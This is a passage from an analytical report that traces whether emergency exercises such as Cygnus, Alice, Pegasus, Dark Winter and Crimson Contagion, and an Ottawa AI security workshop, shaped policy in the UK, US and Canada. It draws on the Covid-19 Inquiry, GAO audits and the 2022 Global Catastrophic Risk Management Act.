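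Hallett concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She accepted that influenza deserved priority, but thought officials had prepared for it almost to the exclusion of other diseases. Exercise Alice covered a dangerous new disease with few cases, and Exercise Cygnus covered millions of cases of a familiar disease. No exercise in any of the four nations covered a dangerous new disease with millions of cases, so nobody practised mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown.

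The mild influenza pandemic of 2009 also encouraged complacency. Cygnus showed that some organisations relied on their memory of that response instead of reading the current plans.

#### Was it groupthink?

Many witnesses blamed groupthink, the tendency of people in a group to think about the same things in the same way. They included former prime minister David Cameron and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. Scientific advisers mostly answered the questions that departments set for them, and some had little time to consider anything else. Two other witnesses, the health official Jenny Harries and the historian Claas Kirchhelle, rejected groupthink as an explanation.

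Hallett thought groupthink was partly responsible, but pointed out that the word by itself only describes an outcome. Blaming groupthink can also be convenient for senior people, because it spreads the blame among everyone. Groupthink may explain why officials did not imagine mass quarantine, but it is a poor explanation for their failure to expand social care, since they had learned about that problem from repeated exercises.

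#### Findings that did not reach local government

Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums took part in Cygnus. All 42 were on the report's distribution list, but the Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained a copy only after another organisation took legal action in 2020. The association learned about Alice in autumn 2022, more than six years after the exercise. Mark Lloyd, its chief executive, told the Inquiry that knowing about the possible need for quarantine "would have changed what we were doing".

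Private care homes and the Royal College of Nursing could not learn from Cygnus either, although the exercise had found that hospitals might discharge patients into social care. Publishing the findings would have given these organisations grounds to ask ministers what they were doing about the shortage of care beds.

#### Staff moved to Brexit planning

In late 2018 and 2019, the government moved many emergency planners to Operation Yellowhammer, its preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board did not meet for a year after November 2018. Scotland's equivalent board stopped meeting for several months, and Northern Ireland paused its work on expanding health and social care.

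Yellowhammer worsened existing delays. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat, had already warned in August 2017 that the Cygnus programme lacked resources. The programme missed its original deadline of early 2018. Hallett concluded that officials would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer.

Emergency planners who also have to respond to each new crisis often postpone preparations for the next one. Roger Hargreaves, a senior Cabinet Office official, counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 that had forced the office to reconsider its priorities.

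### What officials said in their defence

Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister in 2019, argued that Yellowhammer had made Britain "match fit" for Covid-19. He cited about 15,000 extra recruits whom the government could redeploy, a better understanding of its supply chains and larger stocks of critical medicines. Michael Gove, who was responsible for no-deal planning, agreed.

This is a reasonable point, since spare staff and medicines are useful in many emergencies, but they could not replace a testing network or a plan for care homes. Hallett accepted that Yellowhammer had brought some benefits and that politicians must decide how to allocate limited resources, but she judged that the money needed for testing and tracing would have been well spent.

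Earlier preparations had also worked against the threats they were designed for. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, Britain screened travellers and traced contacts, and its three cases did not infect anyone else in the country. It then opened four specialist centres for dangerous airborne diseases, which routinely had two beds each, enough for eight patients in total.

Cygnus also led to at least one clear change. During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country. He refused, and officials developed new protocols for making such decisions. Exercises rarely lead to change this directly, and this one probably did because a minister had to make the decision himself instead of reading about it in a report.

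Matt Hancock, who succeeded Hunt in July 2018, said he felt reassured because a board was to carry out the lessons of Cygnus, but within a few months that board had stopped meeting.

### A lesson identified is not a lesson carried out

Hallett found that British officials had concentrated too much on running exercises and writing reports, and too little on carrying out the lessons. Participants may notice a problem and someone may record what should change, but a government has carried out the lesson only when it can do something it could not do before.

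Quarantine shows how a lesson can disappear between the two:

1. Participants in Alice discussed whether to quarantine people or ask them to isolate at home.
2. The report recommended comparing the costs and benefits of each.
3. The Department of Health did not make anyone responsible for doing this.
4. In September 2016, its board heard that quarantining thousands of people would cause serious difficulties. The department also put a study of East Asian methods on hold to free staff for other work.
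5. When Covid-19 arrived, Britain had no system for mass quarantine, and officials had to design one during the emergency.

A department can accept a recommendation or issue guidance without becoming better prepared. A more useful test for this lesson would be to ask local officials to house and feed 500 quarantined people at two days' notice and see what goes wrong.

After its MERS outbreak, South Korea built isolation rooms and a network of public and private laboratories that could quickly expand testing. It identified and isolated Covid-19 cases early. Participants in Exercise Alice had discussed the same outbreak, but an outbreak that kills people creates far more political pressure than an exercise does.

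Exercises may have helped South Korea too. In March 2020, Reuters reported that the country's disease specialists had practised in December 2019 for an unknown pneumonia from China, and had developed a testing method that they soon needed. They could use it quickly because the laboratories already existed.

Hallett's conclusion that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had implemented past lessons is therefore plausible. It is much harder to say how many deaths this would have prevented, because ministers would still have had to order quarantine or close the border before most people could see the danger.

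### What the Inquiry recommended

Three of the Inquiry's ten recommendations deal directly with these failures. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* page sets out the details.

Recommendation 6 is to hold a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years. The exercise should simulate a pandemic from the first outbreak through several waves over a number of years, and include the needs of vulnerable people. Starting at the first outbreak would prevent organisers from skipping the weeks when containment might still be possible.

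Under Recommendation 7, each government should publish the findings of every civil emergency exercise within three months and, within six months, an action plan that names who will do what. Governments could withhold material for national security reasons. They should also keep all exercise reports in one online archive so that new officials can see what their predecessors learned.

Recommendation 9 is the regular use of red teams, groups that look for flaws in a plan and challenge its assumptions. Members should come from outside government and the civil service, because insiders may share the same assumptions or fear for their careers. A red team might have asked in 2016 what would happen if a disease as deadly as MERS spread as widely as influenza, but it could not have made the department assign staff to work on the answer.

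The action plan is probably the most important of these remedies. Exercises had already revealed many of the problems, but Parliament and the public could not see who was supposed to fix them or by when.

### Exercise Pegasus

The government ran Exercise Pegasus in autumn 2025 and called it the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Every government department took part, along with the devolved governments, local resilience forums and thousands of individuals. The three main exercise days, on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October, covered the emergence, containment and mitigation of a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis.

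This design corrected two weaknesses of Cygnus by starting players at the beginning of the outbreak and using a disease other than influenza. The organisers also included groups from outside government, such as the Voluntary Organisations Disability Group, whose *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) describes its part in the exercise.

Before Pegasus, 17 local resilience forums gave feedback on a smaller tabletop exercise called Solaris. They complained of inconsistent guidance and stretched resources, as The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium* reported. Cygnus had found much the same problems nine years earlier. The organisers planned to use the forums' feedback in designing Pegasus.

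In January 2026, a health minister told the House of Lords that a fourth phase, on recovery, would take place that summer and that a report would follow in the winter (Westminster Brief's *Exercise Pegasus 2025*). It is unclear whether the fourth phase went ahead. As of early December 2026, the government does not seem to have published the report, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the participants did.

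#### The 2026 strategy

The government did use some early findings. In March 2026 it replaced the 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which covers many kinds of disease. It promised about £1 billion for health protection in its announcement, *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published*. The government will draft a bill covering all types of pandemic and will keep replenishing its stocks of protective equipment. The UK Health Security Agency will build services for large-scale testing and contact tracing.

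These plans address real gaps, but many have yet to be carried out. Ministers say Pegasus directly informed the strategy. Without the full report, readers cannot tell which measures came from Pegasus and which the government would have adopted anyway because of Covid-19.

#### Where each commitment stands

The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) accepts much of what Hallett asked for but weakens several parts, most importantly the timetable for publication. The Cabinet Office says it may need up to 12 months to publish the report of a major exercise, four times as long as the Inquiry recommended.

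| Recommendation | The government's commitment | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years | Pegasus, then a proposed national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030, not necessarily about a pandemic | Three phases of Pegasus complete; recovery phase unconfirmed |
| Findings within three months and an action plan within six | Findings within about 12 months, unless there is a good reason to withhold them | Some early findings used in the strategy; full report due this winter |
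| One online archive of exercise reports | Officials were testing options in mid-2025 | No public sign that it is complete |
| Red teams from outside government | A pilot in autumn 2025 and a wider service by autumn 2026 | No published results found |
| An independent statutory body on emergencies | Rejected in favour of expert panels, due to start in April 2026 | No published findings found |

Under the Inquiry's timetable, the findings from the first three phases would have appeared by the end of January 2026 and the action plan by the end of April. The government could have published an interim report, since it already had findings good enough to use in a national strategy, though it can argue that a full report should wait until the recovery phase is finished. A delay also gives staff more time to change jobs before outsiders can ask what they did about the results.

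The plan for red teams has a similar weakness. The Government Office for Science will lead the service, and departments will be able to request it case by case. Britain was very confident in its pandemic preparations in 2019, and the departments most confident in their plans may be the least likely to ask for a challenge.

### How far this applies to cooperation between states

Neither Hallett's account of Alice and Cygnus nor the public accounts of Pegasus mention a foreign government taking part. Exercise Valverde in 2015 may have been an exception, but it is unclear who took part. Guernsey Press' *Island takes steps to prepare in case of another pandemic* (2026) reported in July that Guernsey had joined an "international exercise". The timing would fit the recovery phase of Pegasus, but no public source confirms the connection. Guernsey is a British Crown dependency, so its participation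 would be weak evidence about cooperation between rivals.

Unlike the Munich exercises for international leaders, the British exercises provide almost no evidence about whether states would share samples or accept inspectors. The virus in Pegasus came from abroad, but there is no sign that anyone played a foreign government that wanted to hide it.

The UK's four governments offer a limited comparison with international collaboration. They share a central bank, a civil service tradition and many experts, yet they still found joint preparation difficult. Wales seems to have delayed its work because it was waiting for the UK government to update the 2011 strategy. Hancock told the Inquiry that responsibility for health measures at the border was confused, because the UK government controls the border but health is devolved. Independent states that distrust each other would probably find such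 problems harder to resolve.

The British record is also a warning about any safeguard that depends on many countries. Suppose a safeguard works only if ten countries all carry out an agreed lesson, and each country's chance of doing so is independent of the others. If that chance equals the UK government's completion rate for Cygnus, 8 in 22, the chance that all ten succeed is about 1 in 25,000. At Scotland's rate of 14 in 22, it is about 1 in 90. Countries would probably try harder if they knew that everyone's survival depended on it, but the British government left most of the lessons from Cygnus unfinished even though it had called pandemic influenza its greatest risk.

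British ministers could give their own departments orders, money and deadlines, yet most of the lessons from Exercise Cygnus had not been fully acted on. An international body usually has to persuade governments to do the same work, so getting them to agree on what an exercise revealed may be much easier than getting them to act on it. Britain's experience cannot show how other countries would behave, however, and South Korea did much better after MERS.

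## Tracing scenarios to decisions in the United States and Canada

No public inquiry has traced exercise findings through the American or Canadian government as Hallett's did in Britain. Outsiders have to work from contracts, testimony, audits and the order of events. It is reasonable to say that an exercise or scenario caused a decision if four things are true:

1. The decision came after the exercise.
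2. The people who made the decision knew about the exercise.
3. Documents from the time give the exercise as a reason.
4. No stronger cause explains the decision equally well.

The dates and the officials' knowledge can rule out an exercise's influence on a decision, but they can't prove it. A citation is better evidence, although officials sometimes cite an exercise to justify something they had already decided, and private advice may leave no citation. Checking for a stronger cause is usually hardest, because the crisis that makes officials take an exercise seriously also gives them other reasons to act. It helps to ask whether the exercise could explain why the government acted, or only how soon and on what scale.

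### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, and acted as the National Security Council in a simulated smallpox attack. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president. In the scenario, terrorists release the virus in three shopping malls. After 13 days there are about 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, according to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002). The country had at most 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people, and the organisers thought new production would take two to three years.

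The organisers' assumptions made the shortage look especially frightening. The Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* page cites European outbreaks in which each patient could infect 10 to 20 others. In December 2001, Raymond Gani and Steve Leach estimated in *Nature* that the figure would be between 3.5 and 6. One case leads to 1,000 new cases in the third round of infection if each patient infects ten people, but to 64 if each infects four.

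Supporters credit the exercise with prompting a large vaccine purchase. Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh medical school's magazine, reported that Vice President Dick Cheney watched the videotapes soon after the September 11 attacks and asked for a briefing. Tara O'Toole, one of the exercise's main designers, and several colleagues briefed him that month. According to the magazine, the government ordered new vaccine within the week, and the United States later had 300 million doses.

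The dates are less favourable to this account than they first appear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The government orders 40 million doses from the company later called Acambis |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place |
| July 2001 | Nunn tells a House hearing that the country is unprepared |
| 11 September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington |
| Later in September 2001 | O'Toole and colleagues brief Cheney |
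| 4 October 2001 | Officials announce the first case from the anthrax letters |
| 28 November 2001 | The government orders another 155 million doses from Acambis |

The government had already decided to build up its stock nine months before the exercise. Although Nunn had testified about Dark Winter in Congress, there is no public record of a new order in the 80 days between the exercise and September 11, so the exercise was apparently not enough by itself to prompt one.

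The anthrax letters do not fully explain why the government ordered smallpox vaccine. If it did order the vaccine within a week of the briefing, it probably did so before anyone knew about the letters. Anthrax also does not normally spread between people, and doctors can treat it with antibiotics, so the letters alone did not show that every American might need a smallpox vaccine. Dark Winter may have drawn attention to smallpox, but there was also intelligence about the Soviet weapons programme. D. A. Henderson, who had led the campaign to eradicate smallpox, also became a senior government adviser on preparedness that autumn.

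It is unclear which order Pitt Med meant, since the largest one came two months after the briefing. The story also probably came from O'Toole, whom the university had recently hired. No public contract or announcement seems to cite Dark Winter as a reason. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, cites the exercise in the endnotes to Chapter 26 of his memoir, but he published the book in 2011, so the citation doesn't show what he knew in 2001.

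Dark Winter may well have led the government to order more vaccine, and sooner, but it did not start the stockpile, and September 11 was the stronger cause of the expansion. Even this limited influence depended on circumstances outside the organisers' control, including Vice President Cheney's request for a briefing and an existing contract with a manufacturer. Vaccine was also a remedy that needed no other government's consent, and threats that demand near-flawless collaboration rarely have one.

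### Crimson Contagion

In 2019, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a series of events that ended with an exercise from 13 to 16 August. The exercise involved the White House National Security Council, 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new influenza virus starts in China and spreads around the world. It makes 110 million Americans ill and kills 586,000, according to a New York Times article that Pulse Uganda reprinted.

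HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identified several problems that soon became familiar:

- **Authority.** HHS was supposed to lead the response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments.
- **Money.** HHS would immediately need more than $10 billion for vaccines and other supplies. It thought the main disaster fund would probably be unavailable, because the law did not define an influenza pandemic as a major disaster.
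- **Supplies.** American factories could not make enough masks, syringes, drugs or vaccines, and imports would not fill the gap.
- **Information.** HHS and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, sent the White House separate briefings. States were unsure how to request supplies.

HHS warned that if it bought protective equipment too slowly, other countries would get it first. Buying quickly made sense for one government, but shortages elsewhere would get worse if every rich country did the same. An exercise can therefore improve national preparedness while encouraging the hoarding that undermined cooperation during Covid-19.

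Officials had very little time to act on the findings. HHS had a draft report in October 2019, and Robert Kadlec, the official who directed the exercise, signed the covering message on 9 December. The final report is dated January 2020. HHS and FEMA officials later told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the pandemic began before they could make the changes. That is a fair excuse for not building mask factories, but a less convincing one for not fixing simpler problems, such as deciding who should brief the White House.

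The same confusion arose in the real pandemic. When the first evacuation flight from Wuhan reached a quarantine site in the United States, staff did not know which agency was in charge. In March 2020, leadership of the response moved from HHS to FEMA. On 13 March, agencies issued an adapted pandemic plan that allowed for either HHS or FEMA to lead, which addressed a gap the exercise had found. The same day, President Trump declared a national emergency under the disaster law, which opened the fund that HHS had expected to be unavailable.

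Senior officials knew about Crimson Contagion, and the new plan came after it, but by March the confusion during the actual pandemic was reason enough to change the plan. Homeland Security officials told GAO that the next revision of the main federal plan for biological emergencies would draw on lessons from both Crimson Contagion and Covid-19. The exercise may have influenced these plans a little, but there is no evidence that it led to any important change before the pandemic.

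### Ten years of similar findings

The federal government had received many earlier warnings. GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) counted 74 exercises on biological emergencies between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. The auditors could get after-action reports or other detailed documents for only 42 of them. For some of the others, agencies had not written a report or could not find one.

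GAO then examined 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and 8 from real outbreaks. They listed 155 problems that affected more than one department. About two-thirds concerned coordination or information sharing, and similar problems appeared throughout the decade. GAO chose the 19 reports deliberately, so the proportions may not apply to all 74 exercises. It did not check whether agencies had fixed each problem, but it found that many of the same problems persisted during Covid-19.

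Reports on 28 of the exercises named the capabilities tested. None of these exercises tested the security of supply chains, and only four individual exercises and one series tested logistics. Officials from one state told the auditors that some local governments had been reluctant to take part in biodefence exercises because they thought such a scenario would never happen.

GAO recommended that four departments work through a joint committee to agree on the most important capabilities, set priorities for exercises, report results consistently and look for the causes of recurring problems. These steps would have helped future exercises influence decisions, and the departments generally agreed with the recommendations. But a new national strategy abolished the committee in 2022 without transferring its responsibilities, so GAO closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid". The White House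 now leads the work.

FEMA has made more progress with its own findings. In 2020, GAO criticised it for having no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions. The Department of Homeland Security accepted the criticism and set up a system with deadlines for after-action reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises*. But the results of FEMA's large national exercises are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether the system works. Chris Currie, a director at GAO, told Federal News Network that there had been no comprehensive after-action review of Covid-19.

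### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022, Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to assess global catastrophic risks, write a strategy for protecting civilians and test it in an exercise. Organisers usually run an exercise first, with no assurance that anyone will act on it.

The U.S. Code outlines a scenario for the strategy that is far more demanding than those used in most national exercises. The strategy must assume that disasters have disabled several kinds of critical infrastructure, that state and local governments barely function, and that the armed forces are too busy with a conflict to give much help.

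| Duty | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess global catastrophic and existential risk | December 2023, then every ten years | Published in late October 2024 |
| Add a strategy to federal emergency plans | None stated | No public sign that it is complete |
| Lead an exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy | No public sign of one |
| Send Congress an after-action report | One year after the exercise | No public sign of one |

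The strategy has no deadline, which is a serious weakness. The time limit for the exercise starts only when the strategy is in place, and the time limit for the report starts only after the exercise. The department can therefore postpone all three indefinitely without missing a deadline.

FEMA has continued to run its national exercises. The 2024 exercise covered a hurricane in Hawaii and cyberattacks in Guam. The 2026 exercise, which will finish in 2027, covers terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service does not describe either as a test of the strategy. The 2026 exercise could help prepare for such a test, but it does not appear to assume that state governments have stopped working or that the military is unavailable.

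#### What RAND told the government

The department commissioned the risk assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for it. According to Roger Pielke Jr.'s *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the assessment came out about two weeks before 13 November 2024, roughly ten months after the legal deadline.

In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed the threats that the Act names, with AI as the emerging technology. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. The natural risks from asteroids and volcanoes should stay constant or fall, while human activity is raising most of the others. They could not say with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change.

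Congress had asked for experts' estimates of the total risk over 30 years. The RAND summary gives no total, and the report explains why the researchers do not focus on probabilities. They put the annual chance of a supereruption at about 0.0067 per cent, or 0.2 per cent over 30 years, but found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century that ranged from negligible to over 80 per cent. If the risk were constant, the highest estimate would mean about a 38 per cent chance over 30 years. A total would be hard to interpret because it would depend almost entirely on which nuclear estimate it used, and because not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe.

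The report offers little to anyone planning for an AI emergency. It lists ways to prevent one, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist, but describes recovery measures as "not applicable" because the possible disasters are so uncertain. This is too pessimistic, since officials can plan to isolate a compromised data centre or keep water systems running without knowing exactly what a misaligned AI would do. Within a year, other RAND staff were running games in which players asked for plans of this kind.

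Willis and colleagues recommend more international collaboration and consider the maturity of global governance one of the main influences on future risk. The law is much narrower. It requires the strategy to cover partnerships with allies to provide relief goods, but it does not require anyone to test whether rivals would accept inspections or share warnings.

Nothing public suggests that a scenario or exercise led to the Act. The legal provisions on the assessment and strategy do not cite one, and Covid-19, which had already killed more than a million Americans, is a much stronger explanation. The assessment has not visibly changed any decisions. The Act could still be valuable, but it will not have much force unless Congress gives the strategy a deadline.

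### Canada's AI strategy

The Ottawa workshop on AI and national security took place in March 2025, over a year before Prime Minister Mark Carney released Canada's national AI strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. The department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet co-hosted the workshop, so officials close to the centre of government knew about it. The strategy is therefore an obvious place to look for signs that the workshop influenced policy.

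The strategy is mainly about economic growth and reducing dependence on foreign technology. Eom (2026), in *AI for All, Security for Whom?*, considers it a good industrial plan that borrows the language of security. Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security made a similar criticism in a forum of Canadian security experts. He thought the strategy should have treated loss of control, extreme concentration of power, great-power war and catastrophic misuse as threats to Canada's security, and budgeted for dealing with them.

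| Recommendation in the workshop report | What the critics found in the strategy |
|---|---|
| Promote AI that people can rely on and control | Wider adoption, $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a certification programme |
| Agree in advance how to respond to an AI emergency | No named plan for responding to a major incident |
| Limit AI in key military decisions and negotiate arms control | One sentence linking AI to defence industry policy |
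| Prepare for cooperation that includes rival powers | Partnerships with friendly countries, mostly on markets, computing and standards, and no mention of China |
| Prevent AGI or superintelligence until the risk is tolerable | No treatment of loss of control as a security threat |

The closest match is on reliable AI, but the workshop is unlikely to be the reason. Canada had launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, four months before the workshop, and wider adoption was also attractive for economic reasons. The critics could not find the workshop's more distinctive recommendations, on emergencies and superintelligence.

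The critics disagreed about what the strategy needed most. Marijan argues in *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy* that Canada should talk to states whose values differ sharply from its own, as rivals did during the Cold War. Marijan is a senior fellow at CIGI, which co-hosted the workshop, so this agreement with the workshop's report is not fully independent. In the forum, Matthew da Mota, who co-wrote the report, was more concerned about AI eroding trust in information, and his short contribution did not mention the workshop. Contributors Jennifer Irish and Dave McMahon thought the strategy was a good foundation but wanted more work on disinformation and cyberattacks.

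Canadian companies are not close to building superintelligence. One argument for the government's approach is that a stronger domestic industry could give Canada more influence over the companies that are. Devlen argues instead that because Canada won't build such systems, it should try to shape the rules while it still can. The two approaches are compatible, and an emergency plan would cost very little compared with the billions the government is committing to computing and talent.

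Devlen cited the workshop as a reason to take these risks seriously and noted that more than thirty MPs and senators had called superintelligence a national security priority. His article shows that the exercise was useful to someone outside government, but not that it persuaded the politicians. No public parliamentary or government document seems to cite the workshop as a reason for a decision.

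There is therefore no evidence that the workshop influenced the strategy, but the workshop may have influenced work the public cannot see. Eom suggests that Canada may deliberately keep its military planning for AI secret. Devlen hoped that a long-awaited national security strategy would address the gaps.

#### The scenarios from Policy Horizons Canada

Staff from Policy Horizons Canada led two of the discussion groups in Ottawa, so the unit was familiar with scenarios about superintelligence. The four scenarios it published in February 2026 are mostly about everyday life. In one, AI agents become people's companions and handle their relationships. In another, institutions rush to use unreliable systems, and a woman cannot rent a flat because landlords' software has marked her down for frequent night-time visitors and undeclared tenants.

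Policy Horizons Canada wrote the scenarios to support people who make AI policy or put AI into use, and consulted government analysts and decision-makers. The scenarios came out four months before the national strategy. Both cover privacy, bias and deepfakes, but these were already common concerns, and the government does not seem to have credited the scenarios with a policy change in any public document. The unit also deliberately gave no specific policy guidance, so any influence on the strategy is harder to trace.
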